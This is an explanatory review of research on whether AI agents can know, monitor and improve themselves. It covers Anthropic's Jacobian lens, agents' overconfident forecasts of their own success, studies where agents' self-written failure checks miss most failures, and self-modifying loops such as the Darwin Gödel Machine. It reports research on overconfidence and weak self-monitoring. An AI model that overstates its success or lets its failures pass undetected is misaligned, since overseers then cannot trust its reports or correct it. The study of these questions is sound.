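*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, addresses how much of its own processing a model can report. The researchers built a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each word in the vocabulary, it finds the direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to say that word, now or later. It finds these directions by averaging, over a thousand prompts, how a small change in one layer alters the final layer. At any moment only a couple of dozen of these directions are strongly active, and together they account for at most 10 per cent of the variation in activations.

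This small part controls what the model reports. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and replaced the direction for soccer with the one for rugby, it named rugby. They then split fuller representations of such concepts into the part the lens captures and the rest. Swapping the captured part moved the new concept into the model's top five answers on 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for swapping the rest, even though the rest made up about 93 per cent of the representation.

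The same part also holds some reasoning steps that the model doesn't write out. Given a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the model represents "spider" there before answering 8. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the answer became 6. A system that could report such intermediate steps might find the one where its reasoning went wrong.

But much of the processing never enters this part. The model can continue a passage and break each line at about the right width, which requires some count of characters, yet no number appears in the lens. When the researchers altered the count in this part, the line breaks stayed where they were. If someone asks the model for the count, the number does appear, and altering it changes the answer. So a model may be able to report the result of an automatic process but not how the process works. Misreading a digit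 probably happens in automatic processing too, so a model's sincere explanation of the mistake could easily be a guess.

The lens detects only concepts that correspond to a single token, so some of what seems inaccessible may be something it misses.

### Forecasting success

A system can sometimes predict that it will fail without knowing why. Discrimination and calibration both matter in such predictions. A system discriminates well if it gives higher chances of success to tasks it will pass than to tasks it will fail. It is well calibrated if, for example, it passes 70 per cent of the tasks to which it gives a 70 per cent chance. A system that gives 90 per cent to every task it will pass and 80 per cent to every task it will fail discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated.

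Agents are moderately good at telling their successes from their failures, but they are far too confident. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after their tasks. Some agents that succeeded 22 per cent of the time predicted 77 per cent. Estimates made before the work tended to separate successes from failures better than ordinary reviews of the finished work did, though the difference was not always significant. Calibration was best when the prompt told the agent to look for bugs, which suggests that part of the overconfidence comes from how the prompt is worded.

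Barkan (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, likewise found that every tested model was overconfident, although most were better than chance at telling the tasks they would complete from those they would fail. Several frontier models grew more overconfident as they worked through a multi-step task. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimated chances of success, so the poor decisions came from errors in those estimates. After seeing examples of their own failures, some models became less overconfident and made better decisions, but others did not.

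Part of the difficulty is deciding what a forecast made halfway through a task should predict. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) argues against asking whether the current step is correct, because a long task may have many good routes. Its target for the confidence *c* at each step is the chance of eventual success given everything so far:

*c* ≈ P(*Y* = 1 | *h*)

Here *h* is the history of the task up to that step, and *Y* is 1 if the agent eventually solves it and 0 if not. The forecast doesn't include the cause of a failure, so the invoice agent could correctly rate its chance of success at 30 per cent without identifying whether the retriever or the language model was at fault. The forecast might not even depend on self-knowledge, since some tasks are hard for every agent and an outsider could rate them equally well. Such forecasts can help an improver find risky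 tasks, but an overconfident agent's forecasts will miss many of its failures.

### Could a model inspect its own network?

A model could in principle look for its own faults as a programmer does, with debugging tools rather than introspection. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the parts of a neural network produce its behaviour, provides such tools. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes agents that use them, choosing a tool and its inputs at each step. One tool shows which words a layer's activations favour, and another shows which earlier tokens a component draws on. A third, activation patching, copies activations from one run into another to see how the output changes. The agent is given the relevant components at the start, but in a real diagnosis, finding them would be a large part of the work.

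Models can also be trained to explain their own workings. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained models to describe what their internal features respond to, what activation patching would show, and which parts of an input affected an answer. Each model explained itself better than other models explained it, even when the others were more capable. This ability is probably the nearest thing to a functional self-model of the weights. Forecasting the patching results goes further than describing features, because the model is predicting what would happen if part of it changed. Models also explained a target better the more similar they were to it, so a near copy might do almost as well as the original.

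A model's explanations of its internal states need careful checking. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, one can solve standard benchmarks for describing a model's internal states without any access to those states. A model trained to report an internal signal may instead learn to report something that merely accompanies it. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) reduces this problem by training on cases where experimenters alter the signal directly. It leaves open whether models without such training have any privileged access to their own internal states.

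An explanation must also lead to a change that works, as Autognostic's diagnosis of the Reflecs robot did. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the closest parallel for a network's weights. The researchers reasoned that if a model thinks with things it might later say, changing what it would say should change how it thinks. They trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect, and its behaviour improved in conversations without interruptions. Concepts such as honesty now appeared in the lens during those conversations, and removing them largely undid the improvement. Knowledge of a network's workings can therefore suggest a successful change to it, but here people had the knowledge and designed the change.

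### Which levels do present systems reach?

The four levels of self-description give quite different results for the two parts of an agent.

| Level | Harness | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Complete | Available for open models, as billions of unlabelled numbers |
| Map | A coding model can trace which component calls which, and check this against run logs | The plan of the layers, plus a few circuits that researchers have traced |
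| Functional model | Good where comments, prompts or a record of past edits state the purpose of a part | Fragments, mostly after special training |
| Predictive model | The agent can write down a forecast for each edit, of uncertain accuracy | Short answers and some patching results after training, and overconfident forecasts of success |

Present systems know their harness at the functional level and attempt the predictive level. In the study by Yu and colleagues, for example, the proposer listed the tasks that each edit should fix. Present systems have no usable map of their weights as a whole, and only scattered pieces of knowledge about them at the higher levels.

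A system might still predict the effect of changing its weights without understanding them, if it had enough records of earlier changes. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) gives a model this task. The model receives a full description of a proposed experiment, such as a new way of training, along with any results from past experiments. It must estimate the median gain without running anything. A system that made good forecasts would be at the predictive level for some changes to its weights, even if it could not describe any of its circuits.

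The opacity of the weights also limits what a system can know about its harness. A completion gate does what its code specifies, but the effect of a new sentence in a prompt depends on how the language model responds to it. An agent that can read its whole prompt therefore still has to run the new version to find out what the change does.

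## How does a system find what is holding it back?

A system has to run an edit to find out what the edit does, so trying edits to every part of itself is impractical. It does better to start with the bottleneck, the component or step whose improvement would raise overall performance most. To find the bottleneck, the system has to detect that its performance has fallen or stalled, locate the part responsible, and estimate how much fixing that part would help.

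Success at one step of diagnosis doesn't guarantee success at the next. The owner of the invoice agent might notice more wrong totals this month without knowing why. The owner might then find in a log that the retriever never returns more than five invoices, but if few questions involve more than five, raising the limit would help little. The value of a fix is easiest to estimate for speed, because the times of a system's successive operations add up.

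### What a faster step is worth

The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the basic argument in 1967. Suppose a program takes one unit of time, and one step accounts for a share *p* of it. The rest takes 1 − *p*. If that step becomes *s* times faster, it takes *p*/*s*, and the whole program takes (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*. Dividing the old time by the new gives the overall speed-up:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

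If a step takes 60 per cent of a program's time and becomes three times faster, the new time is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 of the original, and the program runs 1.67 times as fast. If a step takes 10 per cent of the time and becomes ten times faster, the new time is 0.9 + 0.01 = 0.91 of the original, and the program runs only 1.10 times as fast. Removing a step entirely gives the largest possible speed-up, 1/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the step's share of the original time. This limit is 2.5 for the 60 per cent step and 1.11 for the 10 per cent step.

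The bottleneck can also move. After the threefold improvement, the step that used to take 60 per cent of the program's running time takes a third of the new running time. Making that step three times faster again would speed up the program by a factor of 1.29. A self-improving system therefore has to measure itself again after each change.

Amdahl's law assumes that the steps run one after another, that speeding up one does not affect the others, and that the amount of work stays fixed. John Gustafson, another computer scientist, objected to the last assumption in 1988, because people with faster computers tend to give them larger problems. An agent whose searches become faster may likewise run more of them, improving its answers rather than shortening its running time.

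### Profiling

A profiler measures *p*, the fraction of a program's running time spent in one part of it. Many profilers interrupt the program at regular intervals and record which function is running. If one function is running in 600 of 1,000 samples, it takes about 60 per cent of the time. For a program that does one thing at a time, the profile shows which step takes the most time, and Amdahl's law can be used to calculate how much faster the whole program would run if that step were sped up.

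A profile can mislead when steps run at the same time. Suppose the invoice agent takes eight seconds to fetch documents and, meanwhile, five seconds to load a calculator. It needs both before it can continue. The profile assigns five of the 13 seconds of work to the calculator, but loading it faster would save no time because the agent would still be waiting for the documents.

Causal profiling handles this case by testing what speeding up one step would achieve before anyone writes faster code. The profiler slows down everything that runs alongside the step, then subtracts the added delay from the total time. To simulate fetching that takes two seconds less, it pauses loading the calculator for two seconds. Loading then finishes after seven seconds and fetching after eight. Subtracting two from eight leaves six seconds, which is how long the agent would wait if fetching really took six.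 To simulate a saving of four seconds, the profiler pauses loading for four. Loading then finishes after nine seconds, and subtracting four leaves five. Faster fetching therefore can't save more than three seconds, because the agent would still have to wait five seconds for the calculator to load.

### A 23 per cent gain that became 1 per cent

In one real case, AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, achieved a large local gain but a small overall one. Its language models propose changes to a program, an evaluator runs and scores each new version, and a database stores the promising ones for use in later proposals.

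Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to a kernel, a small specialised program, that multiplies matrices during the training of Google's Gemini models, which AlphaEvolve itself runs on. The kernel divides large matrices into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices and on details of the chip. AlphaEvolve evolved the rule that chooses the tile size, using running times measured on real chips. The researchers collected matrix shapes from users of the kernel, gave AlphaEvolve half and kept the other half for testing.

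The new rule made the kernel 23 per cent faster on average than the rule that human experts had written, and it cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives the same two figures, though it isn't independent confirmation because it comes from the same company. The figures are consistent with each other. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes about 19 per cent less time, so it must have accounted for about 5 per cent of training time for the total to fall by 1 per cent. If "23 per cent faster" instead means 23 per cent less running time, the share was about 4 per cent. Either way, even cutting the kernel's running time to zero would have reduced training time by only about a twentieth.

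A 1 per cent saving can still be worth a lot when training is as expensive as Gemini's. But calculating the overall gain from a local one requires knowing the improved part's share of the total time or cost. For example, Google DeepMind (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve reduced write amplification in the Spanner database by 20 per cent. Write amplification is the ratio of data written to storage to data in the original request. The effect on Spanner's overall speed or cost depends on how much of its time or spending goes on writing data.

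People chose the kernel as the target. Novikov and colleagues write that the human defines the "What?" and AlphaEvolve works out the "How?". The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change and writes the evaluator. In VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*, Novikov says his team tries to identify the pieces that would have the most impact if they ran faster. Later users have worked the same way. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a run as starting with a human programmer who provides instructions, code and an evaluator. According to Google Cloud, the scientific-software company Schrödinger identified the two algorithms that were slowing its model training. AlphaEvolve is good evidence that a system can improve an important part of its own training process once people have found that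 part, but not that it can find the part itself.

### Diagnosing wrong answers

Wrong answers are harder to divide among components than seconds are. The simplest method is to sort failures by cause and count them. Suppose the invoice agent gets 44 of 100 questions wrong, and someone works through the logs with these results:

| What went wrong | Failures |
|---|---|
| The retriever missed an invoice | 6 |
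| The language model misread a digit | 8 |
| Both of the above | 20 |
| The planner chose the wrong steps | 10 |

Correcting the misreading alone would repair only 8 of the 28 failures it contributed to, even though misreading looks like the bottleneck because it contributed to more failures than the retriever (26) or the planner (10). In the other 20, the total would still lack an invoice.

Another method is ablation, which means removing a component, or replacing it with something crude, and measuring how much worse the system gets. Novikov and colleagues did this with AlphaEvolve on two mathematical problems. In one test they gave the language models the same initial program every time, so that they couldn't build on earlier successes, and in another they removed the background information from the prompts. On one of the problems they also ran three separate tests in which they used only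 a small language model, let AlphaEvolve change only one function instead of the whole file, and stopped it from evolving its own prompts. Each change made the results, averaged over three runs, significantly worse.

Ablation measures what a part contributes now, which may be very different from what improving it would add. Removing the retriever would make the invoice agent fail almost every question, even if the retriever were already perfect and left nothing to improve. Ablation can also miss the contribution of parts that back each other up. If two search tools find the same documents, removing either one changes nothing, so each looks useless unless both are removed.

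Oracle substitution comes closer to measuring the value of a repair. It replaces a component's output with the correct output and measures how much the final score rises. For instance, an evaluator could give the agent the right invoices for every question and leave the other steps unchanged. The rise is the most that a better retriever could achieve, much as 1/(1 − *p*) is the largest speedup that a faster step could achieve. The method requires knowing the correct output of an intermediate step, and most benchmarks supply only final answers.

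In the example, perfect planning would correct 10 answers, perfect reading 8 and perfect retrieval 6, so the planner now ranks first, although it came last in the count of causes. But perfect retrieval and perfect reading together would correct 34 answers, more than the 14 given by the sum of their separate gains. A system that can make only two repairs might choose planning and reading because they rank highest individually, and correct 18 answers instead of 34.

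Interacting causes have no single correct ranking, because the value of a repair depends on which other repairs the system makes. Testing every combination is rarely practical, since a system with 20 components has 190 pairs and more than a million combinations. A map of the system can narrow the search by showing which components are likely to interact, such as a retriever that feeds a reader.

### Would the system notice at all?

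All these methods assume that somebody knows the system is failing. During development, an evaluator supplies that information. After deployment there may be no evaluator, in which case the system has to detect its own failures.

Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, tested this on agents that write programs to do a task. The finished program runs without calling a language model at each step. An agent improves its program by running it, studying the failures, revising the code and testing the revision. It keeps a revision only if performance on the task improves, so nothing in the loop rewards detecting failures well.

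In the study, agents built on seven models wrote programs for five domains, though most of the results concern Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Seaquest is an arcade game in which a submarine rescues divers, Kangaroo is another arcade game, and Craftax is a survival game. In service autoscaling, the program adds and removes servers as traffic changes. In AppWorld, it compiles a daily report from simulated apps.

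In some program formats, the researchers told the agents to write down the assumptions behind each rule, with a check that runs at every step. A check can confirm the assumption, contradict it or do neither. In most domains, the program raises an alarm once an assumption has been contradicted at least three times and more often than it has been confirmed.

The researchers then froze each program and changed its environment. In one altered version of Seaquest, for example, divers swim away when the submarine comes near. Separate AI sessions that had not seen the programs wrote all but nine of the changes. The researchers kept a change only if they had evidence that the task was still possible. They counted a program as failing if it kept less than half of its original performance, and counted the failure as missed if the alarm went off in fewer than half of the test episodes.

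They compared the agents' checks with three outside detectors. The outcome rule raises an alarm when the program's success count falls below half its normal average. The general monitor learns the usual range of many statistics from 20 normal runs and raises an alarm when a run leaves those ranges. For Codex's programs, the shares of failures missed were:

| Domain | Failures | Agent's own checks | Outcome rule | General monitor |
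|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 168 | 52% | 7% | 5% |
| Kangaroo | 22 | 55% | 9% | 18% |
| Service autoscaling | 25 | 64% | 8% | 0% |
| AppWorld | 28 | 89% | Not available | 61% |
| Craftax | 8 | 0% | 25% | 0% |

The exact percentages are uncertain, because most domains had few programs and few kinds of change. In Seaquest, 5 of the 25 changes caused 187 of the 295 failures across all programs, including those without checks. Cao and colleagues pooled the standard programs of all the models and calculated 95 per cent intervals for the share of failures that the checks missed, allowing for both sources of uncertainty. The lower end of the interval was 40 per cent in Seaquest, 44 per cent in autoscaling and 8 per cent in Kangaroo. AppWorld was the only domain where the whole interval was above one half, with a lower end of 73 per cent. The researchers chose the AppWorld definition of failure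 after two earlier definitions produced too few failures, but they then fixed it before testing 16 new Codex programs, whose checks missed 95 per cent of failures.

### Alarms when nothing is wrong

The miss rates mean little without the false alarm rates, because a detector that always raises an alarm misses nothing. In Seaquest, Codex's checks missed half of the real failures and also raised false alarms in 21 per cent of unchanged episodes. They raised none in unchanged runs of Kangaroo, autoscaling or AppWorld.

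The general monitor raised alarms in at most 3 per cent of unchanged episodes in Seaquest, Kangaroo and autoscaling. However, it also raised them in 52 to 69 per cent of the cases where the environment had changed but the program still worked. In Craftax it raised alarms on 68 per cent of unchanged days, which made it useless. The outcome rule did better, with alarms in at most 5 per cent of unchanged episodes and 11 per cent of harmless changes in the first three domains. But it works only if the program can check whether it is succeeding, and an AppWorld program can't check whether its report is correct.

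Making the alarm more sensitive did not fix the agents' checks. In Seaquest, raising an alarm at the first contradiction cut misses to 11 per cent but produced false alarms in 79 per cent of unchanged episodes. When Codex was told to monitor every kind of object and the range of every number, the resulting monitors missed no failures but raised false alarms in 99.8 per cent of unchanged episodes.

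### The agents could repair what their programs missed

Cao and colleagues also called the agent back for every failure, whether or not it had raised an alarm. They didn't tell the agent what had changed, but it could run the program in the new environment and revise it. Codex repaired 69 of the 77 failures that had raised no alarm in Seaquest, all 37 in autoscaling and all 55 in AppWorld.

These totals include programs in formats without checks. Among programs with checks, failures that were both undetected and repairable made up 48 per cent of all failures in Seaquest, 64 per cent in autoscaling and 89 per cent in AppWorld. The Seaquest repairs are also less varied than their number suggests, because three changes caused 102 of the 107 failures in that part of the study. The researchers excluded another change because no program completed a rescue under it, and repaired programs might have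 failed there too.

Codex could also recognise the failures afterwards. Given unlabelled recordings from Seaquest, it classified all 120 episodes from failing cases as changed and none of the 80 unchanged episodes. But using a language model as a monitor does not work in every case. When the researchers gave another model, GLM-5.2, summaries of the autoscaling service and asked it each day whether anything had changed, it reported a change before one had happened in 57 per cent of the deployments that later failed.

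### Why the checks missed so much

The checks mostly tested the wrong things. One Seaquest program assumed that touching a diver would add one diver on board. When divers began to swim away, the submarine never touched one, so the check never produced a result. Rescues fell from 3.6 per episode to none without triggering an alarm. The assumption was still true, but the program also relied on being able to catch a diver, and Codex had not written a check for that.

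To test this explanation, Cao and colleagues left the programs unchanged and added statistics from the run records to their checks. In Seaquest, statistics they knew to be sensitive to the change cut the misses from 52 to 4 per cent, while the same number of unrelated statistics left them at 50 per cent. Even 32 statistics chosen at random cut the misses to 4 per cent. The records therefore contained many signs of failure, but this does not show that an agent would find them without help.

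Changing the instructions also helped. In new sessions, Cao and colleagues added a paragraph explaining that the program would run alone, that its environment might change without warning, and that Codex would be called back to repair it only if an assumption broke. The share of failures that Codex's checks missed fell from 69 to 6 per cent in Seaquest and from 95 to 0 per cent in AppWorld. The researchers had predicted in writing that the checks would still miss at least 30 per cent in Seaquest and at least half in AppWorld, and they report that both predictions were wrong.

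Codex achieved this by checking results as well as mechanisms. All 16 of the new Seaquest programs set a deadline for the next rescue, while none of the standard programs did. Without these deadlines, the new programs would have missed 70 per cent of failures, about as many as before. The deadlines also caused most of the false alarms, which rose from 6 to 10 per cent of unchanged episodes. In AppWorld, where the program can't observe whether it succeeded, Codex compared different ways of getting the same information, such as requesting a filtered list and having the program filter the full list. These checks raised no alarms on unchanged days.

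Three open models given the same paragraph in AppWorld still missed most failures. Qwen3.8-27B missed 84 per cent, compared with 94 per cent without the paragraph, while Mistral-Medium-3.5 went from 51 to 87 per cent and gemma-4-31B from 86 to 100 per cent. Half of Mistral's standard programs raised an alarm every day, so its 51 per cent doesn't show skill. The difference between Codex and these models suggests that a clear purpose helps only a model that can work out what to measure. The researchers didn't try the paragraph in the other three domains. They also didn't test a loop that selects programs for how well they detect failures, which might help weaker models more.

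### Is detection or repair the bottleneck?

Cao and colleagues used a form of oracle substitution to compare the value of better detection with the value of better repair. They replayed ten-day deployments in which the environment changed before the fourth day, and allowed one repair session, triggered by the first alarm. A score of 1 means that the program achieved as much as it would have without the change. These are the scores for the failing deployments of Codex's programs with checks:

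| What calls the agent | Seaquest | Service autoscaling |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| The program's own checks | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| The general monitor | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| A call on the day of the change | 0.86 | 0.83 |

Replacing the agent's checks with the general monitor gained 0.35 in Seaquest and 0.28 in autoscaling. Keeping the checks but replacing Codex with a hypothetical perfect repairer gained only 0.01 and 0.03, so detection was the bottleneck for Codex. Part of the 0.35 gain in Seaquest came from the limit of one repair session per deployment, which a false alarm before the change used up. When the researchers ignored those early alarms, the gain fell to 0.21.

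The general monitor also calls the agent more often, including after harmless changes. Across the 48 changed autoscaling deployments of programs with checks, the monitor opened a repair session in 83 per cent, while the agent's checks opened one in 42 per cent. The monitor was still the better choice unless each session lost the equivalent of more than 3.7 days of the program's full output.

The bottleneck was different with weaker repairers. In autoscaling, the general monitor raised the score only from 0.38 to 0.46 for Mistral-Medium-3.5 and to 0.47 for gemma-4-31B, because their repairs rarely worked. A perfect repairer with the same monitor would have added another 0.44 for Mistral and 0.41 for gemma, compared with 0.07 for Codex. A developer who applied the Codex diagnosis to either model would therefore have improved the wrong part.

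## How is a bottleneck turned into a specific change, and does the change hit its target?

An improver that knows the planner is the invoice agent's bottleneck still has to choose a specific change and write it. It could rewrite the planner's instructions, give the planner worked examples, add a step that checks each plan, or train the language model on better plans. The change may help for reasons unrelated to the failure that prompted it, or it may fix that failure and break something else.

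### From an explained failure to a planned repair

*Introspective multistrategy learning* (Cox and Ram, 1999) describes a program called Meta-AQUA that makes each step from failure to repair explicit. The program reads simple stories and tries to explain why the characters act as they do. In one story, Lynn hits a ball. If the program knows only that people hit things to hurt them, it may predict that Lynn wants to hurt the ball. It then reads that she actually wanted to send the ball to Elvis, another character.

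Meta-AQUA keeps a trace of its reasoning, including the grounds for each prediction. It first classifies the symptom. Here a prediction conflicts with the outcome, which Cox and Ram call a contradiction. Other symptoms include an impasse, where the program searched for an explanation and found none, and a surprise, where it should have made a prediction but didn't.

The next step is blame assignment, the search for a cause. The program's memory contains general patterns of how reasoning goes wrong. The pattern for forgetting, for example, describes trying to recall something and retrieving nothing. Meta-AQUA uses the symptom to retrieve a candidate pattern, fits it to the trace, and tries another if the two conflict. The cause may be that the program's knowledge, goals, ways of reasoning or input are missing or wrong, or that the program has the right knowledge but fails to retrieve it.

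Each pattern has learning goals that specify how the program's knowledge should change. If Meta-AQUA's memory lacks the idea of hitting a thing to move it, the goal is to acquire that idea. If its memory contains both reasons for hitting but the program retrieved the wrong one, the goal is to separate them so that it retrieves each in the right circumstances.

A planner then chooses learning algorithms that can meet these goals and puts them in order. Even a correct diagnosis can lead to a bad repair if the order is wrong. Suppose one algorithm deletes memories whose confidence is at or below a threshold, and another raises the confidence of some of those memories. If the deletion runs first, the program loses the memories it was supposed to strengthen. Cox and Ram found that Meta-AQUA performed significantly better with learning goals than without them, and that running the algorithms in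 an arbitrary order could be worse than not learning at all.

People had supplied much of what Meta-AQUA needed, including the failure patterns and the learning algorithms, just as they had supplied Autognostic's functional model of the Reflecs robot. Meta-AQUA also had no way to check its repairs. The last step of the published algorithm, "Evaluate Learning", is marked "not implemented". Cox and Ram suggest that the program could check new knowledge the next time it used it, or deliberately try to prove it wrong. Cox, Oates and Perlis later acknowledged that Meta-AQUA does not account for every known kind of metacognition, which is reasoning about one's own reasoning.

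### One failed task, one general proposal

A language model needs no library of failure patterns, because it can read a log and write a diagnosis in plain English. The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on this ability. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, start with a simple coding agent that can run commands and view or replace whole files. The system edits the agent's harness and leaves the language model's weights alone. They ran it separately on two benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, which consists of repair tasks in Python projects, and Polyglot, which has coding tasks in several languages. Each run lasted 80 rounds, and a typical round has five steps:

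1. The system samples a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few children.
2. It draws at random one of the tasks that the parent failed.
3. A reasoning model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's log of that task, including the results of tests hidden from the parent. It proposes one improvement, under instructions to suggest something general and not a fix for that task.
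4. The parent implements the proposal in its own code. It does not see the failed task.
5. The child attempts 10 tasks, and more if it does well. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent.

The best agent solved 50.0 per cent of SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0 per cent for the original. On the full Polyglot benchmark the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The changes behind these gains included a tool for viewing and editing parts of a file, and a procedure that makes several attempts at a task and has a model choose the best.

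The gains carried over to other models and benchmarks. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the original agent scored 19.0 per cent on SWE-bench and the evolved agent scored 59.5 per cent. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, twice the original agent's score. The agent evolved on Polyglot gained less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5 per cent against the original agent's 20.0 per cent.

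Zhang and colleagues also ran two ablations. In one, the original agent made all the edits, so the improver never changed. Progress slowed early, and the highest SWE-bench score was 39 per cent. The other had no archive, and every working child replaced its parent regardless of its score. That run peaked at 23 per cent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that self-editing and the archive are both essential. But the improver read logs of failed tasks in every run, so these comparisons don't show whether the logs guided its edits.

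### Blaming one component

Some newer systems try to target their changes more narrowly. In *Local Prompt Optimization* (2025), a language model marks words in a prompt as the cause of wrong answers, then proposes changes to only those words.

An agent has many more places to edit. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves*, point out that a failure comes with no label showing whether the training data, the harness or the weights are responsible. Each kind of repair also has a drawback. An addition to the harness takes up room in the model's context on every run, and training can damage abilities the model already has. Generating more data from the model's own attempts can't teach an ability that never appears in those attempts. Their system, MetaRSI-v1, has a separate procedure for each kind of repair and a scheduler that decides which to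 apply next. The harness procedure can edit the system prompt, the memory, the built-in tools, the skills, and outside tools and resources that the agent reaches through a standard interface.

Recuris, a system for long tasks, makes the attribution finer still. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses*, divide the agent's memory into four components that the system can edit:

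- a store of skills, which are reusable written instructions
- the format of the working memory, where the agent tracks its goals and their status
- the policy for when to retrieve a skill, and which one
- the checkers, which use the results of tool calls to decide whether a goal is complete

Suppose an agent cancels an order for a customer and the shop's system returns a receipt, but a checker wrongly rejects the receipt. The agent still lists the cancellation as unfinished and retries it until the task fails. The outcome shows only that the agent failed. Recuris also records the working memory, the skill in use, the receipt and the checker's decision at each step, so an improver can see that the checker needs repair, not the cancellation skill.

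A language model with fixed instructions does this diagnosis. It attributes each failure to the component where it predicts a repair would help most, then edits those components and copies the others unchanged. The new version replaces the old one only if it fixes the failures that prompted the edit and does no worse on a separate development set. This check protects existing abilities, but it isn't an independent audit, because the development set is also used to select versions.

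With the detailed record, the model named the right component in 64.8 per cent of cases, compared with 13.0 per cent when it had only the outcome of the task. Even with the record, about a third of the diagnoses were wrong. On τ²-Retail, a benchmark of conversations in which agents use tools to serve customers, Recuris raised the score of Claude Opus 5 from 72.4 to 87.9 per cent and that of GPT-5.6 Sol from 58.3 to 76.1 per cent. Those figures compare agents with and without the whole of Recuris, so they include the benefit of having a working memory and skills at all, and don't isolate the benefit of aiming each edit at one component.

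### Measuring aim

Testing whether a change is aimed at a particular failure requires looking at single edits. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (Rong He, 2026) presents such a test for loops that show the improver a failure drawn at random. If the failure has no influence on the edit, the child should repair it about as often as it repairs the parent's other failures. The draw must be random because a hand-picked target might be easier to repair than the rest. The idea follows an experiment by the biologists Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück, who asked whether bacteria mutate in response to a virus or independently of it.

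Let *e* be the failure that the improver sees. *Y*(*e*) is 1 if the child succeeds on that task and 0 if it fails, and *Ȳ* is the share of the parent's other failures that the child repairs. For one edit,

*d* = *Y*(*e*) − *Ȳ*

Directedness is the average of *d* over many edits. The net score change of an edit is

Δ = (*R* − *B*) / *N*

where *R* is the number of failures repaired, *B* the number of correct answers broken and *N* the number of tasks.

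*d* can be high even when Δ is negative. Suppose a parent fails 40 of 100 tasks. Its child solves the target task and 3of the other 39 failed tasks, but fails 5 of the 60 tasks the parent solved. Then *d* is 1 − 3/39, or 0.92, close to the maximum, while Δ is (4 − 5)/100, a loss of one percentage point.

An edit can be useful even when directedness is zero. Suppose the parent's failures have *k* equally common causes, and a perfect improver always removes only the cause of the failure it sees. It repairs the target every time and any other failure with probability 1/*k*, so directedness is 1 − 1/*k*. This is 0.9 with ten causes but zero with one, even though the edit then repairs every failure the parent had. Directedness is also zero when the improver can't change the causes, for instance when they lie in weights it can't modify.

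### No sign of aim in the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine picks its targets at random and its logs are public, which let He apply the measure to all six runs, though one was only partly released. In 145 cases, an edit prompted by a failed task produced a working child agent that attempted the same task. The child solved the task in 12 cases, compared with 16.4 expected if the edits had not been aimed at it.

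Children repaired 8.3 per cent of targets and 11.6 per cent of their parents' other failures. The 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from −8.2 to +2.0 points. No single run had a significantly higher repair rate for targets than for other failures, and in the main SWE-bench run the children repaired none of their 23 targets.

The main significance test works like a series of bets. Before each edit, a gambler stakes part of their money on the child repairing the target, at odds that would be fair if the edits were not aimed at it. A gambler who starts with 1 and ends with at least 20 has evidence, at the usual 5 per cent level, that the edits are aimed. Averaged over 20 different stake sizes, the gambler would have ended with 0.15, so the test found no significant evidence of aim. The test is valid even though each round of the Darwin Gödel Machine depends on earlier rounds.

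By He's estimate, a less strict test on the same data would have had a 96 per cent chance of detecting a true advantage of 10 points and a 72 per cent chance of detecting one of 6. The edits are therefore unlikely to be strongly aimed at individual tasks, though they may be weakly aimed. The edits also did not favour the target's programming language. On Polyglot, children repaired other failures in that language 6.0 points more often than failures in other languages, but random targets would have produced a gap of 5.4 points.

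The system's design may explain this. The reasoning model must propose a general change, and the agent that writes the code is not shown the failure. Early in the main SWE-bench run, three different failures from two software projects led to the same proposal, to let the agent edit a range of lines instead of rewriting whole files. A change like that could help with many tasks and still show no directedness.

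General benefits should appear in the net score change instead, but the evidence for them is also weak. In the main SWE-bench run, children scored 1.1 points above their parents on average, with a standard deviation of 7.2 points across 39 children. The standard error is about 1.2 points, so the true average gain could easily be zero. A typical edit repaired about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6.

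Giving the improver a diagnosis written by people didn't clearly help either. In some SWE-bench rounds, the system replaced the failed task with a goal from its designers, such as reducing the number of empty patches, where the agent finishes without changing any code. Every child given this goal that reached the longer evaluation produced fewer empty patches than its parent. But many edits produced no working child, and across all attempts the goal raised the chance of a working child with fewer empty patches by 10 percentage points, which was not significant (*p* = 0.21). Edits with a designer's goal changed the score by 0.34 points on average, and edits based on the system's own diagnosis changed it by 0.33.

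### How the score could rise anyway

A loop can make progress without targeting its edits if they vary enough and it builds on the good ones. A simulation of the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench runs assumes that edits have no effect on average, with some helping and others doing equal harm. The size of these effects, the noise in the scores and the share of edits that yield a working agent all come from the real runs. The simulation also follows the Darwin Gödel Machine's rules for choosing parents and filling the archive.

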